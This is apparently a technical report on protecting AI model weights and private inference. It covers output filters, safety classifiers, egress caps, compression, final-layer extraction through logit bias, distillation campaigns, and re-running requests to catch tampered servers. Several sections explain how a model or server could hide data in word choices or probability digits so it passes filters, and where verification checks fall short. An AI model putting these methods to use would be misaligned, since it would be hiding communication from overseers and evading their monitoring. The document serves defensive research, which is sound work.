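A text has a perplexity of 10 if every token in it had a probability of one in ten. If someone picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the perplexity will average at least about 50,000, because no model can predict random choices.

The filter should calculate perplexity over short stretches of text. For example, a 500-token answer might have a perplexity of 10 except for a block of 40 random tokens. The perplexity of the whole answer would be only about 20, which could pass for slightly unusual writing, but the block's perplexity would be thousands of times higher than that of the surrounding text.

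Unusual text is often legitimate, though. Computer code, lists of names, tables of measurements and languages the reference model knows poorly can all score highly. A threshold loose enough to allow them would also let short secrets through. The check also would not catch harmful instructions in clear prose, which would get a low score.

### Safety classifiers inside the boundary

Filtering answers by their meaning requires a model that can understand them. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 use classifiers that are language models and read prompts and answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" describing prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each type, and trained the classifiers on them.

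The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It did not design the system to stop a user from learning a single widely available fact, such as a chemical formula. This scope is much narrower than stopping every unwanted disclosure, and this helps keep false alarms down.

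*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that score an answer as the model writes it, so they can stop the answer partway through. They reduced the success rate of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier version could miss harm when an answer looked harmless by itself. In the new system, a classifier that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes suspicious conversations to one that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that read every conversation in full.

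Those refusal rates are close to false-positive rates, since nearly all real traffic is harmless, but they include a few correct refusals. Even at the lower rate of 0.05%, a million requests would produce about 500 refusals. If ten of the million were dangerous and the classifier caught all ten, 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes. Opening a customer's sealed records after every refusal would therefore expose mostly innocent people. Waiting for several refusals or a second, slower check would be more reasonable.

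These figures also come from the developer's own tests on a few dangerous subjects. They do not measure how well a classifier would detect a leaked memo or another user's personal data. To detect those, the classifier would need to be given details of which information was confidential and who was allowed to see it.

Running a classifier inside a TEE adds difficulties because the classifier takes up GPU memory and needs frequent changes, each with a new hash. Anthropic, for example, aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new jailbreak. Meta's design allows frequent changes by accepting any version that Cloudflare has signed and Meta has not revoked. Meta also lists the thresholds for its "integrity checks" as a separate item, so it can update them without replacing the rest of the system.

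Privacy makes the classifier harder to improve. Anthropic uses offline monitoring to estimate how often its classifiers are wrong. An operator who never sees the conversations can count refusals but can't tell which were mistakes, unless users complain or agree to share examples. Anthropic also exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifiers for legitimate scientific work. A service that hides its users' identities would need another way to prove that a request came from an exempt organisation, such as an anonymous credential.

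### Why filters miss hidden messages

All these filters check the text of an answer, so they work best when the problem is visible in the text. If a model prints a 64-character key, a pattern rule matches its length and a perplexity check gives it a high score.

Suppose a user asks when a meeting is, and the model can answer "The meeting starts at noon" or "The meeting begins at noon". Both sentences are correct, harmless and equally natural. But if the model and the person reading the answer have agreed beforehand that "starts" means yes and "begins" means no, the sentence also carries one bit of secret information. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data in this way is called steganography.

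Both sentences pass format and pattern rules, and their perplexity is nearly the same. A safety classifier treats them as the same answer, which they are for anyone who does not know about the agreement. Training a better classifier on more examples would not solve this, because an honest model might have written the same sentence. Blocking one of the verbs would not help much, since a normal paragraph contains many similar choices. An answer with 20 two-way choices could carry up to 20 bits, so 13 answers could carry a 256-bit key.

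This kind of leak requires the model, or the software controlling its choice of words, to cooperate with the recipient. A user who only wants forbidden instructions doesn't need it, so it matters mainly when the model owner, the serving software or the model itself may be trying to get data out.

A gate could disrupt such a message by having a second, trusted model reword each answer. This would replace many of the original model's choices, but it could introduce errors, and it would not suit code or quotations, where the exact wording matters. The reworded answer might also keep the original order of points and selection of facts, which could still carry part of the message. The alternative is to run the request again on a trusted copy of the model and check whether the original made the choices it should have.

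## Limiting how much can leave

Everything an attacker sends takes up bytes, even a hidden message that passes every filter. An egress cap limits those bytes with only a counter and a way to stop traffic, so it works however the attacker disguises the data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, draws the same contrast between ways of checking what AI chips are doing. Rate limits use only the amount and speed of communication, while network taps usually read the content.

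A cap on outgoing data is well suited to protecting model weights because a 1 TB model is 500 million times the size of a 2 KB reply. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in.

### How long the weights would take to leave

The basic calculation is

days to remove the weights = model size ÷ bytes the attacker can send per day

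*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by one of the same researchers, gives the example of a 1 TB model behind a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day. The cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the service's normal traffic, so it has to be at least 1 TB a day. At that cap, an attacker who takes over all of the capacity can export the whole model in one day.

The traffic figure is a rough guess for OpenAI, and its calculation contains an error. It starts from about a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and converts them to 500 GB at two bytes per token, but the correct result is 2 TB. Correcting this raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB a day, and the attacker would need only six hours. A commenter on the post used Google's token counts and other public figures to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data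 centre per day and a model size of 1 to 10 TB. With those ranges, the attacker would need between about two and a half hours and ten days.

Dividing the cap among several sites can slow the theft of a model. If ten sites share the traffic equally, each needs a cap of only 100 GB a day, so an attacker who controls one site needs ten days to export the model. An attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in one day. Dividing the cap therefore helps only if breaking into one site does not give access to the others, so the sites need separate administrators and credentials.

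An attacker who uses the whole cap leaves no room for customers' answers, and customers will complain. If the operator investigates whenever a tenth of the answers at a site go missing, the attacker has to stay below a tenth of the cap.

| What the attacker controls | Usable bytes per day | Days to remove 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cap, at a single site or across all ten | 1 TB | 1 |
| One of ten sites | 100 GB | 10 |
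| All ten sites, staying under the alarm | 100 GB | 10 |
| One of ten sites, staying under the alarm | 10 GB | 100 |

Smaller models get much less protection from a daily export cap. Some organisations run a public model with a private LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that specialises the model for their work. The post puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB. With a cap of 1 GB a day, a 100 MB adapter could leave in 2.4 hours, so a customer whose main secret is an adapter can't rely on a cap designed for full-sized weights.

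### Busy periods and detection

Another commenter doubted the one-day figure, asking whether every request to OpenAI could fail for 24 hours without anyone noticing. They thought that how much an attacker can actually export depends on how much spare capacity the operator leaves for busy periods and how long an obvious attack can continue.

Spare capacity is the more serious problem. If normal traffic is 1 TB a day and the cap is 2 TB, an attacker can send an extra terabyte a day without displacing any answers. Customers would see no disruption, so the operator would have to notice the rise in volume.

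The post's author agreed that a cap needs some spare capacity but expected it to stay within the same order of magnitude. The author also suggested a token bucket, a common rate-limiting method that allows short bursts. Here a "token" is permission to send some bytes and is unrelated to a model's tokens. The bucket fills at a steady rate up to a fixed size, and sending data drains it. Suppose it fills at 1 TB a day, or about 11.6 MB a second, and holds 50 GB. After a quiet period, the service can send at three times the filling rate for 36 minutes. Over any 24 hours, it can send at most 1.05 TB.

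The author replied that a cap is a backstop for when monitoring fails to detect a theft. A cap is also easy to check, since it should need fewer than 200 lines of code or could be set by a wire's bandwidth. A thief might otherwise finish before anyone could react, but a cap makes the theft take days or weeks, which gives staff time to find and stop it. If the cap makes the theft take, say, two years, newer models will have overtaken the stolen one by the time the thief has it.

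This answer is reasonable, but it makes the cap's value depend on how fast the operator responds. A ten-day delay does not help an operator who takes a month to investigate an alert.

### From a 2024 proposal to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt argued for upload limits in 2024. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* recounts his example of a GPU connected to the outside by a single wire that carries at most 100 GB a day. Even an attacker with full control of the GPU could not remove data faster than that. He also noted that text compresses better than weights, so an operator could compress the model's answers and set a lower cap.

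Part of the case is economic. If a developer's best model produces far more text, measured in bytes, than the size of its weights, the developer would often do better to spend more on training a larger model. This keeps text output and model size roughly comparable. Since 2024, developers have also released smaller models that do more reasoning before they answer. Smaller weights are easier to steal, but outgoing traffic can shrink too, because the service doesn't have to send the reasoning to the user.

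Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls introduced with Claude Opus 4. They restrict the rate of outbound traffic from the environments that hold the model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that removing the weights before detection would be very difficult, so the May 2025 limits were not yet that low. The company gave no figures, but said the work had forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems.

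Little has come out about these limits since. A commenter on the compression post quotes an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 that refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". That size is encouraging because larger weights take longer to export, but the time can't be calculated without knowing the cap.

The most demanding version is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft that sets out requirements for RAND's highest security level. It would keep the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks of machines, each within one building, rather than TEEs. Hardware at the boundary would limit the outbound rate, and any larger transfer would have to go on encrypted physical media.

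The draft proposes several ways to work within such a limit. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the boundary. The model's reasoning can stay inside while only its final answer leaves. A powerful model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. But the limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, since the sites could not exchange large updates over a network.

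Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a bandwidth threshold, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. They say the method assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the necessary outputs, and they call for other controls where they are not. Their network has no outside connections and serves the developer's own staff, so the draft does not show that a public chat service could work under the same limit.

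None of these caps needs a TEE. The SL5 draft also requires accelerators that isolate their memory from the host and can attest to their software, but the limit at the boundary should hold even if an attacker defeats those protections. That limit does depend on an honest operator, which a developer can provide if it owns the building. In a rented data centre, the host controls the network link and can ignore the cap if it wants the weights.

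A model owner who distrusts the host has to enforce the limit inside the TEE, in a monitor that also controls shared memory. No limit helps if the host stores the encrypted weights and obtains the key.

### Compressing answers before encryption

Compression shortens data by using short codes for likely sequences and long codes for unlikely ones. Good encryption makes every message look random, so no sequence is more likely than another. Compressing an encrypted message therefore saves no space and usually makes it slightly longer. In a confidential service, the software inside the TEE has to compress the answer before encrypting it, and the user's device has to decrypt it before decompressing it. The host can't do either step without the user's key.

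Language models are good compressors because they predict text well. Rinberg and colleagues use a method called arithmetic coding, which would work like this in a confidential service:

1. A small public model inside the TEE reads the answer so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token.
2. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the coder spends about −log₂ *p* bits on it. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten.
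3. The TEE encrypts the resulting bits and sends them.
4. The receiver decrypts them, runs the same small model to get the same probabilities, and recovers the exact text.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations with Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The compression ratio, which is the compressed size divided by the original size, was 0.18. Adapters trained on particular topics, such as code or fiction, halved this to 0.09. Choosing the adapter automatically from the user's prompt gave 0.10. The common compression program gzip did much worse, at 0.77, partly because they applied it to token numbers, which are already more compact than ordinary text.

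If the user doesn't need the exact wording, the model can first rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this reduced the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039. Generating ten short versions and choosing the smallest reduced it to 0.034. Selecting answers by size changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the tests covered mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, and did not measure whether shorter explanations were harder to follow.

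The most extreme method is a version of the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. If Haiku behaves identically on both sides of the boundary, the same questions can be generated on the protected side, so they don't have to cross it and only Opus's ten answers, one bit each, have to leave.

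The next table applies each ratio to the two earlier examples, assuming the operator lowers the cap to match the compressed traffic. The ratios come from different kinds of text, so the results are only rough estimates.

| Method | Ratio | Time to remove a 1 TB model | Time to remove a 100 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| gzip | 0.77 | 1.3 days | 3 hours |
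| Small model | 0.18 | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Small model with adapters | 0.09 | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Short rewrite | 0.034–0.039 | 26–29 days | 2.6–2.9 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006–0.0037 | 270–1,700 days | 27–170 days |

The last row is not a realistic target yet. Rinberg and colleagues report that on problems Haiku got wrong and a larger model got right, the method corrected 23% to 72% of Haiku's answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But in their control, Haiku answered its own questions and did nearly as well.

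| Test | Rescued when Haiku answers | Rescued when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| AIME | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Geometry showed the largest gain of the eight tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, which needs no bits from Opus. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which a deployed model would not. Asking 100 questions brought only small and inconsistent gains. Some answers don't suit a yes-or-no format. If the small model can't calculate the square root of 17, for example, questions about its method won't supply the digits. The blog post describes the scheme as not ready for production.

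Arithmetic coding is much closer to practical use, but the sender and receiver need identical probabilities. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and one mismatch can corrupt the rest of the message. The user's device also has to run the small model, which is demanding for a phone. Encryption adds a fixed overhead to each message, commonly including a 16-byte tag that detects tampering. That tag is nearly 13 times the size of a ten-bit answer. Sending many users' answers together would spread the overhead, but a trusted gateway would then have to separate them on the receiving side. Padding to hide the length of answers would also take up some of the space saved.

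The attacker can also compress the weights. Weights usually shrink less than text, but researchers are working on more compact forms. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse copy at a quarter of the size needs a quarter of the time to export it. To estimate how long a theft would take, an operator should therefore divide the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not of the original file, by the cap.

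### Secrets too small to cap

No practical byte limit stops a 32-byte key or a few sentences of dangerous instructions from leaving. Even if compression let an operator cut the daily cap from 1 TB to 1 GB, 31 million such keys could still leave each day.

Research ideas can also be small. According to a separate RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make AI training more efficient, a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights also exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND warns that stealing these insights could save a rival years of work.

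### Extracting part of a model through its answers

An outsider can sometimes calculate part of the weights from replies that the service is supposed to send. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models with OpenAI's permission.

To choose each token, a language model first calculates a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width of the model. Its final layer is a matrix **W**, which turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. If g(p) is the list for prompt p, the scores are

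z = **W** · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens, for example, while the widths of the open LLaMA models run from 4,096 to 8,192. Although each token gets a score, the scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways. An attacker who could see every score could find *h* by sending random prompts until every new list of scores was a combination of earlier ones. In a test on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the number of independent lists stopped growing at about 2,048, the model's true width. A standard matrix calculation on the same lists then gives **W**, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

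Commercial services did not show every score. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a "logit bias" to the score of any token they chose. The attackers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token R that was already likeliest. If y is the logarithm that the service returned for each token, then for a boosted token i

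zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered all the scores relative to R, which was enough for the attack.

Extracting the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost about $4 and $12. The attack also revealed their widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not confirmed before. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the widths, which OpenAI verified. They estimated that extracting the full layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

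The attack on ada took fewer than 20 million requests. At 100 bytes each, the replies would total less than 2 GB, or 0.2% of a 1 TB daily cap. But the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method past the final layer and found no immediate practical use for that layer alone. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

### Copying abilities by distillation

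A competitor may be able to copy a model without its weights by training a "student" model on the answers of the stronger "teacher". This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences, argues that distillation is a more practical way to copy someone else's language model than recovering the weights, because it requires only standard training tools and no knowledge of the teacher's architecture.

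In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

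If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, or about 4 KB, all 16 million would come to 64 GB. That is about 6% of a 1 TB daily cap, and each answer went to an account that was allowed to receive it. A cap low enough to prevent this would leave too little traffic for the service to run.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, reports Google's claim that commercially motivated actors had queried Gemini up to 100,000 times to copy it. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that Chinese firms were using intermediaries and unauthorised resellers to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. These companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also uses its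 findings to argue for export controls on chips. China has rejected the claims. It is harder to establish how much the traffic contributed to the resulting models than how much traffic there was.

Anthropic has since said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Applied to the earlier 16 million exchanges, that cut would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, at least as many as the roughly 150,000 in DeepSeek's whole campaign. The estimate is Anthropic's own and may miss distillers the company has not detected.

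### Limiting queries and probabilities

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes judging a defence against a specified attacker. The attacker is defined by a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile, which describes what the service returns, such as reasoning or token probabilities. A service can partly control the number of queries and the interface.

Query limits per account are the simplest control. They work against one person with one account but are much less effective against a network of accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, 24,000 accounts could still make 16 million requests in a week. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing them as the company banned them. Checking who opens an account makes replacements more expensive, so it should accompany any query limit.

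Even that does not cover data the distiller obtains without requesting it from the service. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been acquiring logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. The service had already delivered the answers in those logs to customers who stayed within their limits.

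Restricting probabilities is more effective, because most users need only the text. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to do it:

- **Remove the logit bias.** This is the simplest defence, but some customers use the bias to keep answers in a required format. A list of forbidden tokens would meet part of that need without allowing the attack.
- **Forbid using the bias and seeing probabilities in the same request.** The attack is about ten times cheaper with both. An attacker with only the bias can still work out scores by adjusting it until a different token wins.
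- **Add noise to the scores.** Enough noise stops the attack but makes the scores less useful to honest customers.
- **Limit the number of biased requests for each prompt.** The service then has to remember prompts across all accounts, since an attacker can open several, and that record creates a privacy risk.

Returning token probabilities also gives a compromised server more room to hide data. Five 32-bit probabilities sent with each token add 160 bits, while the token itself carries at most about 17. The server could hide a secret in the last digits of the probabilities without changing the text of the answer. If customers need probabilities, rounding each to one of 16 levels would reduce the 160 bits to 20.

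Text-only answers still allow distillation. To make it harder, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, use a language model to reword the reasoning that accompanies an answer, so that a student model learns less from it while the answer stays correct. They report a strong effect with no loss in the teacher's performance. Rewriting can also plant a watermark that shows up in the student, but only after the copying has happened. Withholding the reasoning also saves bytes, but it isn't a complete defence. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

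With end-to-end encryption, these controls have to run in different places. The host or provider can count requests and check accounts without reading anything, so query limits don't need a TEE. Removing probabilities or rewriting reasoning has to happen inside a TEE, before the answer is encrypted. Detecting a campaign is the hardest part, because Anthropic recognised these campaigns partly by large numbers of similar prompts across many accounts. A provider that can't read prompts would still see shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. To compare prompts, it would need a classifier in a TEE that retains some information about different users' requests. A service like Meta's doesn't allow this, because its servers keep nothing after a session.

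## Checking answers by re-running them

Inference verification checks for hidden messages by re-running a logged request on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results. It is used because an egress cap only slows such messages, and a filter misses them because the text looks normal. If the trusted copy writes "The meeting starts at noon" but the user received "The meeting begins at noon", the server may have changed the verb on purpose.

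Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two honest runs of the same request can give different answers. The computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A checker that has the seed can repeat the server's random choices, which leaves very few answers that an honest server could have given.

### The procedure

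Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe how a company could catch a compromised server that hides pieces of the model's weights in its answers:

1. A gateway between the model server and the users records each prompt, the answer sent, the seed, and the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate checker draws a random sample of these records and keeps its choice secret.
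3. The checker runs each sampled request through a trusted copy of the model with the recorded seed.
4. It compares every token in the recorded answer with the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
5. If the differences go beyond what honest servers produce, the security team investigates.

The sample of answers to re-run has to be secret, because a server that could predict it would hide its messages in the other answers. The sample can be fairly small, however many answers the service sends. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, about 460 randomly chosen answers have a 99% chance of including at least one that does. Recognising that an answer carries hidden data is harder and usually takes evidence from several answers.

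The checker feeds the prompt and the whole recorded answer into the model at once, and the model calculates its predictions for every position in parallel instead of writing the answer again token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say this often processes tokens three to five times as fast. For requests with short prompts, checking every answer would therefore add very roughly a fifth to a third to the computing time, and checking one in a thousand would add almost nothing.

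Feeding in the recorded answer also stops one difference from causing others. If the server generated "begins" where the copy would have generated "starts", the copy still scores the next token as a continuation of "begins".

The check can run before or after the user receives the answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could hold each answer until it passes and generate a new one if it fails. This could block leaks as well as report them, but every user would have to wait for the check, and the service could not easily stream its answers.

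### How a seed fixes the next token

Once the model has given every token in its vocabulary a score, many serving programs, including vLLM, choose one by Gumbel-Max sampling. The program draws a random number for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, which controls how much the randomness matters. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates gᵢ = −ln(−ln u), which is called Gumbel noise.

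Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model is choosing between three tokens to follow "The meeting":

| Token | Score from the model | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| begins | 1.8 | 1.1 | **2.9** |
| is | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

With this seed, the model outputs "begins", although "starts" had the higher score. Over many seeds, it would output "starts" 49% of the time, "begins" 40% and "is" 11%, which are the probabilities the model assigns to them. A perplexity filter would accept "starts" here because it is a likely word, but a checker with the seed would detect that only "begins" is correct.

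### Why honest servers disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU does a vast number of additions for each token, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests it is handling.

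Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ran one request 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers.

Rounding rarely changes which token is picked unless two tokens nearly tie. In the table, "begins" won by 0.6, far more than a typical rounding difference. But suppose another seed gave "starts" a total of 2.40 and "begins" 2.39. If one machine's rounding lowers the score of "starts" by 0.02, that machine picks "begins", while another honest machine with the same seed picks "starts".

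In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they did not, usually only two or three tokens were possible. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers split. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation. The share rose to 99.8% when they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, so much of the disagreement seems to come from how a busy service runs.

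An operator can remove most of these differences by using GPU programs that always add in the same order. The checker could then require an exact match, because harmless differences in computation could no longer explain an altered token. Karvonen and colleagues accept that this works when the hardware and software are fixed, but they expect many services to mix chips and programs, which would require some tolerance for mismatches.

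### Grading a mismatch

A checker that raised an alarm at every mismatch would accuse honest servers constantly. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, instead measures how badly the sent token lost:

difference = total of the winning token − total of the sent token

If the server sent the winner, the difference is zero. In the table's example, sending "starts" gives 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6, and sending "is" gives 2.6. In the near-tie, sending the wrong token gives only 0.01. The checker limits extreme values, averages the differences over many tokens, and compares the result with the average for trusted servers.

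Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether a provider was running the model it advertised. They point to a bug at Anthropic that worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected it. In their tests, Token-DiFR needed only 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between a normal model and one whose weights were cut to 4 bits each to save memory. It was less sensitive when the trusted servers used different types of GPU, because this widened the range of honest results. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average difference did not reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 even after 10,000 tokens.

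A high score doesn't prove tampering. Karvonen and colleagues also tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, and two of those with high scores used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. The checker therefore needs the server's prompt format and sampling method as well as the model's weights. An outsider can check only open models this way. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to approve, but they expect that checking it would require extra records.

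The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations. It can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But it only confirms that the right model processed the text, not that the model chose the words, so it is little help in finding hidden messages.

### How much an undetected server can send

Rinberg and colleagues use a similar score to limit what a careful attacker can leak. They define a game in which the attacker controls the model server and has a partner outside, and the two can agree on any code in advance. The server then receives a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and has to write an answer from which the partner can recover the string. The attacker loses if the checker flags the answer or the partner gets any bit wrong. A checking rule is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the attacker wins hardly more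 often than by guessing.

The limit depends on how many tokens the checker would accept at each position. If it would accept |A| tokens, the server's choice among them carries at most log₂ |A| bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, the server could send an average of 0.02 bits per token. Without a check, it could pick any token in the vocabulary and send about 17 bits per token.

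The researchers tested four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, on 500 real chatbot prompts. Their rule sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if an honest server could plausibly have chosen it with that seed. Any other token is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices (for example, the top eight) before the noise is added, and "dangerous" if it is not.

A server running Qwen3-30B-A3B could reportedly leak less than 0.5% of the maximum without being detected, or under 0.09 bits per token. This would slow theft by a factor of more than 200, so with 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one.

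That comparison overstates how much the check helps, because a server that sent arbitrary tokens would produce gibberish, which an ordinary filter would catch. A server that had to write natural text would start from a lower rate, so the check would slow it by a smaller factor. The figure also depends on the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker chose them.

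It is also unclear how often the rule flags honest tokens. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The abstract may just be missing a percent sign, but the paper only plots the rate, in percent, and has no table of exact values to confirm this. For 500-token answers, the higher rate would mean about five false flags per answer, and the lower rate would mean about one in every 20 answers.

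### What the limit assumes

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server can send data out only through the text of its answers. Their limit does not cover a server that signals through the timing of its messages or leaks data through shared memory. They also exclude attackers who can physically take the hardware.

The log must record what the user received, and nobody may alter it afterwards. If a compromised server kept the log, it could record the honest answer and send a different one. Every outgoing answer must also match an incoming request, so that the server cannot send unrequested messages.

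The server must not be able to influence the seeds either. If it could, it would have some control over which tokens the re-run produced, and a perfect match would no longer show that the answer was honest.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the check only compares the server's output with the approved model's. If someone has trained that model to hide messages, the trusted copy will produce the same messages and every token will match. The tokens will also match if a prompt tricks the model into repeating a confidential memo, because an untampered server would have repeated it too. Inference verification therefore defends against tampered serving software, but a model owner still needs other ways to examine the model itself.

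### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any one answer, so the checker has to combine evidence from many. Combining it carelessly produces false alarms. If a test has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest answer, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 honest answers, and on a busy service it will almost certainly flag one soon.

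Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published a solution in October 2026. The checker can look at their test after every answer, for as long as the service runs, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%. It works like this:

1. The checker uses 125 honest answers to set seven thresholds for the margin, which is the gap between the two highest totals at a position.
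2. It uses another 125 honest answers to estimate how often an answer contains a mismatch at or above each threshold. It takes a cautious upper estimate in case the sample was unusually clean.
3. It starts with an evidence score of 1 for each threshold. Once mismatches have been more frequent than that estimate, it raises the score after each answer that contains such a mismatch and lowers it after each answer that doesn't.
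4. It averages the seven scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch above a certain threshold. The test might multiply the score by 5.5 for each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 for every other answer. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 200 to one in 200, or 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that the second set of 125 answers gave a misleading estimate. If tampering raised the share of answers with such a mismatch to 50%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 11 answers. In the real test, the multipliers depend on the answers checked so far.

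The margins are necessary because even honest answers often contain mismatches. Between 41% and 87% of them had at least one, depending on the model. Most mismatches happened where the leading candidate tokens were nearly tied. In the closest ties, honest servers disagreed with the checker on roughly 10% to 40% of tokens, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the winning token had a wide lead.

The researchers tested two attackers on four models. Only one attacker knew the seed, so the other could not tell which token the checker expected. For each case, they collected 250 answers and drew from them repeatedly to make 1,000 streams of 250 answers each.

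| Model | Leak without the seed (bits per token) | Median answers before the alarm | Highest leak tested with the seed (bits per token) | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
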